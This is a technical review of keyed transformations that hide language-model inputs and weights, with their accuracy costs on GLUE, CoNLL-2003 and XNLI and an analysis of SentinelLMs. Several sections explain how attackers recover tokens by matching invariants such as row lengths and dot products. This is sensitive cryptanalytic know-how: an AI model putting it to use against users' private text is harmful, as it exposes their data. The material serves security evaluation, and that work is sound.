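# Secret-key transformations of model weights and embeddings: what they protect and what they cost in accuracy

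## What keyed transformations hide and how they are judged

A keyed transformation is a change to a neural network's weights, embeddings or inputs that depends on a secret key and leaves the network usable without decrypting it first. Developers of language models use these transformations when one party must do some of the work on a text or a model but should not be able to read it. For instance, a cloud provider can run a model on a customer's transformed text, and a phone can run a company's transformed model. Developers are drawn to the approach mainly because the transformed network runs on ordinary hardware at close to its ordinary speed. The main concern is that the adversary has the transformed numbers and can study them for as long as they want.

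Whether a scheme is worth using depends on its utility loss and its leakage. Utility loss is the drop in task score from the original model to the protected one. Leakage is how much of the hidden material an attacker recovers. Either is easy to avoid alone, since publishing the original model loses no accuracy and sending random numbers leaks nothing.

### From a sentence to a label

Suppose a clinic uses BERT, a text-reading model that Google released in 2018, to sort patients' comments into positive and negative, and one comment is "Anna Berg liked the clinic in Oslo." The software first splits the sentence into tokens, which are words or word pieces, and looks up each token's number in a fixed vocabulary. BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 entries, and that of Qwen3.5-27B, a recent generative model, has about 248,000. Each token's number selects one row of the embedding matrix, a table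 with a vector of d numbers for every token in the vocabulary. In BERT's base version d is 768, so the sentence's eight tokens (seven words and a full stop) become eight vectors of 768 numbers each.

Those vectors pass through a series of layers, twelve in this case. In each layer, an attention step updates every vector using the vectors at other positions, so the vector for "Berg" can reflect that "Anna" comes before it. A feed-forward step then transforms each vector separately. Both steps mostly multiply vectors by weight matrices, which are tables of numbers set during training. The vectors passed from one layer to the next are called hidden states.

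Normalisation rescales each vector along the way to keep its size in a workable range. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation (Technical Report)*, give the form that most current generative models use, RMSNorm:

RMSNorm(x)ᵢ = wᵢxᵢ / √((x₁² + … + x_d²) / d)

Here w is a learned vector of weights. BERT's older layer normalisation also subtracts the mean of the coordinates first. In both cases, every output coordinate depends on all d inputs, which limits the secret transformations that can be applied to them.

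A small final matrix turns the last hidden state into one score per label, and in the example "positive" should score highest. A generative model's final matrix, the model head, is much larger because it scores every token in the vocabulary as a possible next token.

Developers rarely train such a model from scratch for a single task. They usually start from a public checkpoint, an openly available model already trained on a large body of text, and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of labelled examples. The attacker can download the same checkpoint, and this matters a great deal.

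The simplest keyed transformation is vocabulary permutation, in which the user secretly reshuffles the token numbers and moves the rows of the embedding matrix to match. If "Oslo" used to be number 2,031, for example, the server might now receive 19,204, find the same vector in that row and compute exactly the same label, so utility loss is zero. But the row still holds nearly the same 768 numbers as in the public checkpoint, so a server that compares the two tables can work out the permutation. *DeepInvert* (Huang, Hong and Wei, 2026) therefore rates permutation alone as limited protection. A quantity that survives the transformation is called an invariant, and an attacker can use it to match protected values to public ones.

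### Who holds the key, and against whom

Some methods, such as passkey-protected versions of BERT, hide the user's text from the server that runs the model, and the user holds the key. Researchers usually assume the server is honest-but-curious, meaning that it runs the computation correctly but tries to learn what it can. In the setting that Huang and colleagues describe, the user either runs the first few layers locally and sends transformed hidden states, or runs none and sends only reshuffled token IDs. The server knows the model, including its architecture, and sees everything the user sends. It can also apply the same kind of protection to public text, using its own keys, to create training data for an attack.

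The protection fails if the server can read the text. An embedding inversion attack tries to recover the original tokens from embeddings or hidden states, and the usual score is top-1 token recovery, the share of tokens for which the attacker's first guess is right. Lin and colleagues add a slower threat, in which a server monitors a customer's traffic for months and counts how often each disguised token appears. The most frequent ones probably stand for common words.

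A data owner who hides training examples also keeps the key, but hands over much more material. The party that trains the model receives the whole transformed dataset, normally with the task labels, which training needs, and can keep it indefinitely. The protection fails if an attacker reconstructs the examples, in whole or in their sensitive parts. Having more data probably helps the attacker. In one *DeepInvert* experiment, top-1 recovery on sentences outside the attacker's collection rose from 34% to 55% as that collection grew from zero to 1,821 protected sentences.

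The third case reverses the roles. A model owner ships a private model to somebody else's device and wants to hide the weights from the person holding it, who may well be a paying customer. The owner controls the key, often by placing it in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated part of the processor that the device's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The rest of the device works on weights disguised by an obfuscation primitive, such as a permutation or a scaling. Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of AI on mobile devices, write that such an adversary can copy the model file out of the app, dump the device's memory, and watch the program while it loads and runs the model. They count exposure of parameters and structure for unauthorised reuse as a confidentiality failure, and they require protection for every form the model takes on the device,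 including decrypted buffers in memory.

An attacker can steal a model without recovering its exact weights. Experimenters therefore let the attacker build a surrogate model, a copy, and measure how close its accuracy comes to that of the stolen model. They compare the result with the white-box reference, which is the accuracy an attacker reaches with the full weights, and the black-box reference, which is the accuracy an attacker reaches with only the public checkpoint and a little task data. If the surrogate does no better than the black-box reference, the protection has held. A related design trains the model itself to perform badly for anyone without the key, and it fails if an attacker restores the performance.

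### Other ways to hide the same things

Ordinary encryption protects a model while it sits on a disk or crosses a network. *CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) is a current example that extends Safetensors, a popular file format for open models. It encrypts each weight matrix with its own random key, encrypts that key with a master key, and leaves the file's header readable but signed. At loading time, the program checks the signature and the access rules, fetches the master key, decrypts each matrix on first use and keeps the decrypted version in memory. The threat model covers an adversary who has the file but no key. A keyed transformation of weights has to stop an adversary outside this threat model, a device holder who may legitimately run the model and can look at its memory.

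The slowdown is almost entirely in loading. Loading time for Qwen3-32B rose from 21 to 108 seconds in the Transformers library and from 8 to 112 seconds in vLLM, a faster serving program. Generation speed afterwards barely changed, and there is no utility loss because the decrypted weights are the original ones.

Homomorphic encryption goes much further and lets the server compute on encrypted text that only the user can decrypt. The schemes used for language models handle additions and multiplications, so developers must replace functions such as the softmax in attention with polynomials. They must also periodically refresh the encrypted values, which requires heavy computation. Running times have fallen quickly. A system called THOR needed 602 seconds for one BERT-base input on an Nvidia A100 GPU, and *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cut that to 24.6 seconds on the same type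 of GPU. On the newer H100, *TurboFHE* reports 15.0 seconds for BERT-base, and 94.5 seconds for Llama-3-8B just to read a 128-token prompt. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports 366 seconds for a prompt of that length on one H100. The server in that implementation holds the weights unencrypted, so the method protects the prompt but not a private model.

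Secure multiparty computation splits each secret number x into random-looking shares, x = x₀ + x₁ modulo a large power of two, and gives one share to each of two parties. Neither learns x unless they collude. *FuseFSS* (2026) reports that two servers can process a 128-token BERT-base input in 1.15 seconds, with 0.89 GB of communication and 13.7 GB of key material prepared in advance for that single input. A 64-token LLaMA-7B input takes 8.9 seconds and 134 GB of keys. On four GLUE tasks, BERT-base's accuracy stayed within 0.25 points of the ordinary model's.

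*From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security for hosted models, notes that both cryptographic methods require the provider to run the protocol, and that their latency is still orders of magnitude higher than that of plain inference. By contrast, a server running a model under a keyed transformation performs something close to the normal computation.

TEEs are the harder competitor. A cloud operator can place the whole model and the user's text inside one, and the overhead is now small. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) measured throughput losses of 4–8% on H100 GPUs. On the newer B200, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) found losses of about 1–3% with careful configuration and 30–40% with stock software. Asad and Grunseid both work for a confidential-computing company. Where such hardware is available, speed is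 no longer much of an argument for keyed transformations. The remaining arguments are that a TEE requires trust in the chip maker and that many older machines lack the hardware. Lin and colleagues rest their case on the second, pointing out that many existing clusters contain processors with no such isolation.

Differential privacy adds random noise that no key can later remove. In training, the noise limits how much any single example can influence the finished model. A parameter ε sets the limit. Adding or removing one example can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε (about 2.7 when ε is 1), apart from a small allowance. The noise also lowers accuracy. In tests reported in *FIBER* (2026), RoBERTa-base, a retrained variant of BERT, scored 87.5 on the inference task MNLI after fine-tuning without noise. At ε = 1, it scored 81.1 with a standard private method and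 84.8 with the paper's own.

Adding noise during training also does not protect the prompts that users send afterwards. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) reports a test of GPT-2 Small, fine-tuned with differential privacy at three values of ε. At each value, a nearest-neighbour search over the hidden states of 1,500 new text fragments found the right fragment every time. Some text protections instead add noise to the vectors a user sends, and some combine that noise with a keyed transformation.

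### The benchmarks

Most of the accuracy figures for protected models come from GLUE, a set of nine English tasks that researchers at New York University and elsewhere assembled in 2018.

| Task | What the model decides | Usual metric |
|---|---|---|
| CoLA | whether a sentence is acceptable English | Matthews correlation |
| SST-2 | whether a film-review sentence is positive or negative | accuracy |
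| MRPC | whether two news sentences mean the same | accuracy and F1 |
| QQP | whether two questions from the website Quora ask the same thing | accuracy and F1 |
| STS-B | how similar two sentences are, from 0 to 5 | Pearson and Spearman correlation |
| MNLI | whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither | accuracy |
| QNLI | whether a sentence contains the answer to a question | accuracy |
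| RTE | whether one text entails another | accuracy |
| WNLI | whether a sentence still follows after a noun replaces its pronoun | accuracy |

The choice of metric can change how well a model appears to perform. Roughly 70% of CoLA's sentences are acceptable, so a broken model that labels every sentence acceptable scores about 70% in accuracy. Its Matthews correlation is zero, on a scale from −1 to 1 that accounts for correct and wrong answers in both classes. *FuseFSS* lists 83.43 for BERT-base on CoLA in a table of accuracies, so that number is not comparable to another paper's Matthews correlation.

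XNLI extends MNLI's three-way classification task to fifteen languages. It is scored by accuracy, and chance level is one third. Researchers commonly fine-tune a model on English and test it on the other languages. For a protected model, this shows whether the transformation has damaged the links between languages that make such transfer possible.

CoNLL-2003 is the standard test of sequence labelling, in which the model labels every token rather than the whole sentence. The task is named entity recognition, which means finding the names of persons, organisations, locations and miscellaneous entities in news text. Models are scored by entity-level F1 = 2PR/(P + R), where precision P is the share of predicted entities that are correct and recall R is the share of true entities that the model found. A predicted entity is correct only if its type and both its boundaries match the true entity.

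Token accuracy penalizes the same errors far less than F1 does. The sentence "Anna Berg liked the clinic in Oslo." has eight tokens, counting the full stop, and two entities, the person "Anna Berg" and the location "Oslo". A model that marks "Anna" as a person, misses "Berg" and finds "Oslo" labels seven tokens correctly, an accuracy of 87.5%. Only one of its two predicted entities matches one of the two true ones, so its F1 is 50%. A model that finds no names has an F1 of zero but a token accuracy of 62.5%, which would be higher on real news text, where names are sparser. In *DeepInvert*, Huang and colleagues found that two noise-based text protections, CAPE and DP-Forward, reduced F1 on CoNLL-2003 to exactly zero at their recommended settings.

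### Why both numbers must come from the same model

Nearly every protection has an adjustable setting, such as the amount of noise or the degree of blending between similar tokens, that raises or lowers accuracy and leakage together. *DeepInvert* reports this pattern for ObfusLM, which combines a vocabulary permutation with such blending. On SST-2, unprotected BERT scored 92.7%. At ObfusLM's looser setting, accuracy was 89.2% and the attack recovered 80.7% of tokens; at the stricter setting, accuracy was 85.1% and the attack recovered 61.9%. Pairing the looser setting's accuracy with the stricter setting's recovery would give a loss of 3.5 points and 61.9% leakage, a combination that no tested version of ObfusLM achieves.

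A fair comparison also requires the same task and underlying model, since a protection that preserves accuracy on film reviews can sharply reduce it on entity recognition. Another laboratory can repeat a measurement of utility loss, whereas a leakage figure shows only how much one attack recovered. At ObfusLM's stricter setting, for example, an earlier attack, InvBert, recovered 28.1% of the tokens, less than half of what Huang and colleagues later recovered from the same protection.

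## The algebra that lets a secret transformation cancel

Most keyed transformations rest on one identity. Let X be the vectors entering a layer, W the layer's weight matrix and M a secret matrix that has an inverse. Then

(XM)(M⁻¹W) = XW

because M and M⁻¹ meet in the middle and multiply to the identity matrix. A server that receives XM and M⁻¹W can multiply them as usual and get the right answer without ever holding X or W.

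If x = (3, 1) and W = [1 2; 0 3], where the semicolon starts a new row, the original layer computes xW = (3, 9). Suppose the key is M = [2 1; 1 1], whose inverse is [1 −1; −1 2]. The user sends xM = (7, 4), the server holds M⁻¹W = [1 −1; −1 4], and their product is (7 − 4, −7 + 16) = (3, 9). Vocabulary permutation is a special case in which M contains only zeros and ones and reorders the rows of the embedding matrix.

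The server can still read the output (3, 9). To hide that too, the key holder multiplies the weights on the right by another secret matrix N, giving M⁻¹WN, and builds N⁻¹ into the next layer. *Privacy from Symmetry* (Yukhimchuk, Shulga and colleagues, 2026) proves that a whole transformer can run in this disguised form, with the user removing the last matrix from the output.

Whoever computes M⁻¹W needs both the weights and the key. The user can do it if the model is public, but a private model makes this harder. Mohan (2026), in *On a group of invariances in a class of functions*, sketches an exchange in which Alice sends Rx, for a matrix R that only she knows, and Bob's model absorbs R⁻¹ into its first layer. But if Bob performs this step himself, he has R⁻¹ and can recover x. Lin and colleagues suggest performing it inside a TEE or under homomorphic encryption.

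### Which matrices fit which layer

If a model consisted only of linear layers, any invertible matrix could serve as the secret transformation. Transformers also contain nonlinear steps, and for each of these, transforming the input and then applying the step must give the same result as applying the step and then transforming the output. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) lists the matrices that meet this condition for the common building blocks. The paper focuses on how networks train, and much of the other work on this algebra comes from model compression.

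ReLU, an activation function, replaces negative numbers with zero, so it turns z = (2, −3) into (2, 0). With the key M from above, zM = (1, −1), which ReLU turns into (1, 0). The correct disguised result would have been (2, 0)M = (4, 2). Swapping the coordinates or multiplying each one by a positive number does work with ReLU, because every negative number stays negative. If the activation also squares its output, Mohan's formula turns a factor of 3 in the input into a factor of 9 in the output, and the next layer can divide by 9. GELU, which BERT uses, and SiLU, which many current models use, are curved, so scaling fails and only permutations work.

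Gated feed-forward steps restore some freedom to transform the weights. They multiply the input by two weight matrices, apply SiLU to only one of the results, multiply the two results coordinate by coordinate, and multiply the product by a third matrix. The branch without SiLU, called the "up" branch, is linear, so the key holder can multiply each column of its matrix by a secret number and divide the matching row of the third matrix by the same number without changing the output. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) describes this rescaling. Rotations do not work here. *GaugeQuant* (2026), which looks for rotations that make models easier to store in few bits, notes that feed-forward weights cannot fully absorb them.

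RMSNorm divides a vector by its length, up to a constant, so the secret matrix has to preserve lengths. Only orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect vectors, do this. A matrix Q is orthogonal if QQᵀ is the identity, where Qᵀ is Q with its rows and columns exchanged. For example, Q = [0.6 −0.8; 0.8 0.6] turns (3, 4) into (5, 0), and both have length 5. The earlier key M doesn't preserve lengths. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, −3) both have length 5, but M turns them into (10, 7) and (5, 1), which have lengths 12.2 and 5.1, so no single correction factor works for both.

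A rotation does not commute with RMSNorm's learned weights. Folding these weights into the next weight matrix beforehand solves this, because the bare normalisation that remains does commute with rotations. *SliceGPT* (2024) calls the resulting property computational invariance and uses it to shrink models, and *QuaRot* (2024) uses it to run them at 4-bit precision. If the weights are not folded in, permutations and sign flips still pass through RMSNorm, as *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) proves.

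BERT's layer normalisation is harder to handle because it subtracts the mean. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this singles out the direction (1, 1, …, 1), which a general rotation moves, and that *SliceGPT* avoids the problem by folding the subtraction into neighbouring weights. This conversion is harder for BERT because it normalises after each residual addition, so the rescaled vector feeds the next residual branch as well as the next weight matrix. Permuting the coordinates still works if the learned scales and offsets are permuted in the same way.

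Some designs use a general invertible matrix with RMSNorm. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) does this by adding a correction matrix inside the normalisation, so that the layer divides by the length the vector had before it was transformed. Whoever runs the layer therefore computes the original lengths, so using a more general matrix does not hide them.

A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, x + F(x). If the input is xQ, the layer must produce F(x)Q so that the sum keeps the same Q, since xQ + F(x)Q = (x + F(x))Q. The same secret matrix is therefore used from the first layer to the last, unless the designer modifies the residual branches to change it along the way. When layers share the matrix, the weights of each one give an attacker evidence about the same key. Yukhimchuk and colleagues found that an attack combining all layers was substantially stronger than one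 using a single layer, although private fine-tuning reduced both to near-random recovery.

Attention allows a wider choice of secret transformations. For every position it computes a query vector q, a key vector k (unrelated to the secret key) and a value vector v, and it scores a pair of positions by the product qkᵀ. If the key holder multiplies the query weights by any invertible matrix A and the key weights by the transposed inverse of A, A cancels in every score. Attention only takes a weighted average of the values, so any invertible matrix applied to the value weights cancels against its inverse in the output weights. The key holder can also reorder the heads, which are parallel copies of this computation within a layer.

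Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. It exponentiates each score separately, so a matrix that mixes scores would ruin the result. But if the key holder shuffles the positions, the weights are shuffled the same way, and the weighted average stays the same as long as the values are too. The position information and the mask that keeps a generative model from attending to later tokens must also move with the tokens.

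Rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which most current generative models use, greatly restrict the choice of A in the attention scores. RoPE rotates successive pairs of coordinates in each query and key by an angle that grows with the token's position. This rotation comes between A and its inverse, so they cancel only if A commutes with the rotation. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) proves that the only matrices that work are those that rotate and scale each pair of coordinates separately. According to *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026), A has 16,384 free numbers in a 128-dimensional head without RoPE and 128 with it. Grouped-query attention reduces the total further, because query heads that share a key vector must also share A. For a layer with 32 such heads in 8 groups, the two restrictions together reduce 524,288 free numbers to 1,024.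 Any invertible matrix can still transform the value weights.

### Where accuracy drops after all

If all the secret matrices cancel, the protected model computes the same function as the original in exact arithmetic, so it scores the same on every benchmark. Rounding can change the outputs, but the difference can be tiny. *Your Query Is My Key* (2026) cites a result by Wang and Wang that valid transformations of this kind preserve a transformer's outputs to machine precision.

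Rounding causes large errors when the secret matrix is close to having no inverse. For example, M = [1 1; 1 1.001] has the inverse [1001 −1000; −1000 1000]. In exact arithmetic, (3, 1)M = (4, 4.001), and the inverse turns this back into (3, 1). A computer that keeps three digits stores (4.00, 4.00), which the inverse turns into (4, 0) instead of (3, 1). Orthogonal matrices do not magnify errors in this way, and permutations at most change the order in which the computer adds numbers.

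Lin and colleagues build their keys by adding λ times a random matrix to an orthogonal one, with λ = 0.3 by default. In their tests on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, accuracy fell drastically at λ = 3.0 in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps between two and three significant digits. They attribute the drop to overflow (numbers too large for the format), but BF16 covers nearly the same range of magnitudes as the usual 32-bit format, so lost digits seem the likelier cause. In *Amulet*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) disguise weights on a user's device. They report only minor deviations from the original model, which they attribute to floating-point precision.

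Deliberately added noise does not cancel. In the method that Lin and colleagues call covariant obfuscation, the user adds random noise to the embedding matrix and the model head before permuting them. The resulting error can grow from layer to layer. If one layer's error is at most e₁, and the next layer magnifies differences by at most a factor L and adds an error of at most e₂, the combined error is at most L·e₁ + e₂. If L is 1.5 at every layer, the bound on the first error grows by a factor of about 11 million over 40 layers. A bound this loose gives almost no guarantee of accuracy, so designers have to run benchmarks.

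Changing the architecture can also reduce accuracy. Yukhimchuk and colleagues replaced RMSNorm's learned weights with a single number, instead of folding them into the next layer, and trained the models from scratch. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by between 0.13% and 1.97% across four models. Folding should have avoided this increase for an existing Llama checkpoint.

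Zero loss also applies only to running a model. Training a disguised model further can give a different result from training the original. *Same Function, Different Gradients* points out that scaling the query weights up and the key weights down scales their gradients the opposite way. If the factor is 10, a step of plain gradient descent moves the underlying query weights a hundredth as far as before and the key weights a hundred times as far. A learning rate that suited the original model may therefore work badly for the disguised version.

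### What an attacker can still measure

Wherever the secret matrices cancel, they expose an original quantity. For example, the server has to compute the true attention scores for the model to work. Lin and colleagues tested an attack that recovers text from these scores. With only noise in the embeddings, it recovered 87.14% of tokens, and adding the key matrices did not change that figure. Recovery from hidden states, which the key matrices do change, fell from 40.0% to 0.82% when the matrices were added. The designers had to shuffle heads and blocks of coordinates to reduce recovery from the scores to zero.

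Each family of keys leaves different properties unchanged. Reordering the rows of a table leaves the set of rows unchanged. Multiplying a column by a secret positive number leaves its direction unchanged, so an attacker can remove the key by dividing the column by its length. An orthogonal matrix Q preserves the dot product of any two vectors, since (xQ)(yQ)ᵀ = xQQᵀyᵀ = xyᵀ, and therefore also preserves lengths, distances and angles.

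A four-word vocabulary is enough to show how an attacker uses this. Let E be the public embedding matrix and e one of its rows.

| Word | Public row e | Row after sorting | Length | e(EᵀE)⁻¹eᵀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | (3, 4) | (3, 4) | 5.00 | 0.311 |
| liked | (1, 2) | (1, 2) | 2.24 | 0.071 |
| clinic | (5, 1) | (1, 5) | 5.10 | 0.914 |
| Oslo | (2, 6) | (2, 6) | 6.32 | 0.704 |

Suppose the user secretly reorders the rows, and the server receives (5, 1), (2, 6), (3, 4) and (1, 2). The server can identify each word by looking up its row in the public table, where (5, 1) is "clinic", so it does not need to try any of the 24 possible keys.

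The user can strengthen the key by also reordering the columns, but the server can still match the rows if it first sorts the numbers within each one. Lin and colleagues credit this attack to Thomas and colleagues. If the user instead multiplies the table by an orthogonal matrix, there are infinitely many possible keys, but the four rows keep their lengths. Those lengths are all different, so the server can use them to match the rows.

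Even an arbitrary invertible matrix M does not give enough protection if the server has the whole table. The quantity in the last column is the same for EM as for E, whatever M is, and reordering the rows does not affect it either. With M = [2 1; 1 1], the row for "clinic" changes from (5, 1) to (11, 6), but its value is still 0.914. Lin and colleagues describe an attack of this type on their own scheme, using the query weights. Such invariants can also help a model's owner. *Ghost in the Transformer* (2025) uses them to detect reused models with disguised weights.

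In practice, fine-tuning can prevent an attacker from identifying tokens by the lengths of their vectors. Yukhimchuk and colleagues identified nearly 100% of tokens this way when the user kept the public embedding matrix, but 0.0% after fine-tuning the matrix on medical abstracts. That attack used only lengths, which give one number per token. Distances give an attacker far more to work with, since 1,000 different vectors have 499,500 distances between them. The designers acknowledge that distances and repeated tokens remain visible and may support stronger attacks than the ones they ran.

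### Why the number of keys misleads

Designers often argue that a secret permutation is secure because there are too many possibilities to guess. *PermLLM* (2024) shuffles the attention scores of h heads over n positions, which allows h!(n!)ʰ permutations. With 32 heads that is more than 32!, or about 2.6 × 10³⁵, and the paper concludes that the chance of guessing the right one is negligible. It notes that shuffling preserves the set of elements, but considers only an attacker who enumerates all possible inputs. *CENTAUR* (2024) also cites a "huge secret key space", based on vectors of 768 coordinates or more, and reports that two attempts to crack the permutation failed.

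These counts are correct, and they limit an attacker who guesses keys. BERT's vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens has about 30,000! permutations, a number with some 121,000 digits. But a server can match unchanged rows to the public ones in under a second. If fine-tuning has shifted the values slightly, the server can compare every protected row with every public one. A modern GPU finishes those roughly 900 million comparisons in seconds.

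*When Shuffling Fails* (2026) demonstrates the gap on key-value caches, the stored key and value vectors that a server reuses while generating text. The attacker first calibrates the attack with a probe of 2,048 tokens. A probe that repeats the same token is very effective against one defence, which shuffles positions within blocks. Swapping identical rows changes nothing, so the shuffle visibly affects only the position of the marker that opens the text. A block of 16 tokens has about 21 trillion permutations, but this probe can produce only 16 different results. A control that also shuffled the coordinates of each vector did not show this collapse in the number of results.

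After calibration, the attack recovered all 359,936 tokens in one set of tests, though not their order within a block. It also recovered every token from caches produced during live inference in vLLM. The attacker must calibrate it separately for each model, block size and secret, so it works only if the user keeps the same secret between the probe and the private text.

When an attacker can match an invariant, security therefore depends on how many tokens have the same value of that invariant, or values close enough for noise and fine-tuning to confuse them. Having more possible keys does not make the tokens harder to identify. In the four-word table, no two words share a value in any column, so the attacker identifies all four.

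## Benchmark results for passkey-protected BERT and RoBERTa

In *SentinelLMs*, Mishra, Li and Deo (2024) converted BERT, RoBERTa and a multilingual BERT into versions that accept only text hashed with a user's passkey. To measure utility loss on sentence classification and sequence labelling, they fine-tuned these versions on GLUE, CoNLL-2003 and XNLI and compared them with the original models. They conclude that the protected models perform on a par with the originals. That seems right for most tasks, and the two large exceptions are probably due more to the choice of baseline than to the key. However, the transformation in the released code is so mild that one could predict similar performance from the algebra, which makes the benchmarks less informative than they look.

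### From passkey to prediction

To convert the model, the user first replaces every entry in its vocabulary with a code computed by BLAKE2, a standard hash function. BLAKE2 turns any string into a fixed-length code that can't feasibly be reversed. It also accepts a key, so the same word gets a different code under a different passkey. The key is essential because the original vocabulary is public. Without a key, the server could hash all 30,000 of BERT's entries and look up each code it receives.

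The user also applies a "glide reflection" to each entry's embedding vector, usually several times, and shuffles the codes and vectors together. In Mishra's code for *SentinelLMs*, shuffling is an option the user switches on when converting the model. Without it, "Oslo" would have a new code but keep its old row number, and the server could identify the token from the row number.

The converted model then needs fine-tuning for its task on examples whose tokens were hashed the same way. Mishra's fine-tuning program takes the passkey as an argument, so whoever runs it unmodified has the key. A user who wants an untrusted party to do the training would have to hash the examples first.

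At run time, the user's device splits "Anna Berg liked the clinic in Oslo." into tokens, hashes each one with the passkey and sends the codes to the server. The server finds each code in its table, runs all the model's layers as usual and returns "positive". A token always has the same code under a given key, so an attacker could guess tokens from how often their codes appear.

### What a glide reflection does to BERT

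For an embedding vector e, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *An Inversion Attack Against Obfuscated Embedding Matrix in Language Model Inference*, write the glide reflection as

e′ = e − 2 · (e·l / l·l) · l + t

The first two terms reflect e across the hyperplane perpendicular to the vector l, and adding t then shifts the result. If l and t were arbitrary secret vectors, this could change each coordinate differently. But Lin and colleagues found that the released code sets every coordinate of l to the same random number a, and every coordinate of t to the same random number b, both between 0 and 1.

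This simplifies the formula a great deal. Let m be the average of e's d coordinates. Then e·l is adm and l·l is a²d, so the fraction is m/a, and multiplying it by l gives m in every coordinate. The secret number a has disappeared, and what remains is

e′ = e + (b − 2m)(1, 1, …, 1)

So a glide, or any sequence of glides, adds a single number to all the coordinates of a token's vector. For example, if e = (3, 1, 2) and b = 0.5, then m = 2 and the glide adds −3.5, giving (−0.5, −2.5, −1.5). A second glide with b = 0.9 adds 3.9 and gives (3.4, 1.4, 2.4), which is the original vector plus 0.4. If b were 0.5 both times, the second glide would restore the original exactly.

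BERT and RoBERTa remove that number straight away. Both add a token's vector to a vector for its position (and one for its segment of the text), then apply layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of the coordinates. In the example, this subtraction turns both (3, 1, 2) and (3.4, 1.4, 2.4) into (1, −1, 0). The key changes vectors only along the direction (1, 1, …, 1), which is the direction that makes layer normalisation awkward for general rotations. Before any fine-tuning, the converted model therefore computes the same function as the original, apart from rounding.

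Fine-tuning should not make the original and converted models diverge either. The loss does not depend on the added number, so both models receive the same updates if they are trained on the same examples in the same order. Mishra describes the method as a quick adaptation that lets the model understand encrypted text, but with the released formula the model has nothing to adapt to. The same property also leaks information, because the differences between coordinates are preserved, and Lin and colleagues used them to recover every token.

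They also tried the stronger version, in which every coordinate of l and t is random. Accuracy fell to nearly 50%, which is chance level on a task with two labels. This is probably because the added vector is much larger than the original one, and fine-tuning evidently could not compensate. Random numbers between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of about 0.29, whereas the coordinates of BERT's embeddings are typically a few hundredths.

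The conversion command in Mishra's example sets an "embedding rescaling factor" of 2, which could still cause some real loss of accuracy. If this doubles the token vectors but not the position vectors, it changes their relative scale, and layer normalisation would not undo that. The algebra also does not apply if the published scores came from a different version of the code.

Mishra and colleagues left out generative models, which fit this design poorly. Users can read a classifier's label directly, but a generative model would return its tokens as irreversible hashes. The user could look up each hash in a table, but the model head would also have to score the hashed tokens. In many models the head shares its weights with the embedding matrix, so the added number, which differs from token to token, would distort the scores. RMSNorm, unlike BERT's layer normalisation, would also fail to remove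 that number.

### Names and other languages

Mishra and colleagues tested two keys. The table gives their results on CoNLL-2003 and on the two GLUE tasks where a protected model scored well below its baseline.

| Model and task | Metric | Original | One key | Other key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, CoNLL-2003 | F1 | 94.92 | 94.36 | 94.27 |
| RoBERTa, CoNLL-2003 | F1 | 95.66 | 95.37 | 95.56 |
| RoBERTa, CoLA | Matthews correlation × 100 | 67.8 | 59.05 | 60.57 |
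| RoBERTa, RTE | accuracy (%) | 78.7 | 70.04 | 68.95 |

The largest loss on CoNLL-2003 was BERT's, at 0.65 F1 points. This is small relative to the score, but it widened the gap between F1 and a perfect 100 by about an eighth, from 5.08 to 5.73 points. RoBERTa lost 0.29 points with one key and 0.10 with the other. If a protection made similar names harder to tell apart, scores on this benchmark would probably reflect it.

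These scores almost certainly come from the validation split, which developers use while building a model, not the test split. Mishra's example command for CoNLL-2003 runs training and evaluation but not prediction. A related script in Hugging Face's *Text classification examples* (2021) has the same options, and it requires a validation file for evaluation and a test file for prediction. The scores also fit the validation split, since BERT-base usually reaches only about 92 on the test split. The keyed and original models can still be meaningfully compared with each other, but the 94.36 is not comparable to another paper's test score.

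The validation split contains 5,942 entities, so if precision and recall are roughly equal, BERT's largest loss corresponds to about 39 more missed entities. A different random seed could plausibly account for much of that difference.

Mishra and colleagues tested multilingual BERT on XNLI both in-language (trained and tested in the same language) and zero-shot (trained only in English). Without protection, the model scores 77.3% on Spanish after training on machine-translated Spanish and 74.3% after training on English. The corresponding scores for Chinese are 74.2% and 63.8%, so transfer between languages lowers accuracy even without a key.

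Mishra and colleagues also report parity on the multilingual data, both in-language and zero-shot. The zero-shot result is more interesting because fine-tuning on English text barely changes the embedding rows of Chinese tokens. If a key damaged the embeddings, training might repair the English rows but leave the Chinese ones broken, and zero-shot accuracy would then fall much further than in-language accuracy. In the released code, however, layer normalisation removes the number the key introduces, so it does no damage in any language and one would expect parity in both settings.

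### Where the GLUE baselines came from

Mishra and colleagues took the original models' GLUE scores from published results instead of rerunning the models. This matters because the published BERT and RoBERTa scores come from very different training procedures. Their BERT baselines match, after rounding, the scores in *Text classification examples*. Their RoBERTa baselines match, except on CoLA, those in Hugging Face's *RoBERTa base model*, a description of the public checkpoint. The following table gives the published scores for all nine tasks, along with those from Hugging Face's second BERT run, which used 16-bit numbers for part of the computation.

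| Task and metric | Validation examples | BERT-base | BERT-base, 16-bit run | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA, Matthews correlation × 100 | 1,043 | 56.53 | 56.78 | 63.6 |
| SST-2, accuracy | 872 | 92.32 | 91.74 | 94.8 |
| MRPC, accuracy | 408 | 84.07 | 83.58 | 90.2 |
| STS-B, Pearson correlation × 100 | 1,500 | 88.64 | 88.71 | 91.2 |
| QQP, accuracy | 40,430 | 90.71 | 90.67 | 91.9 |
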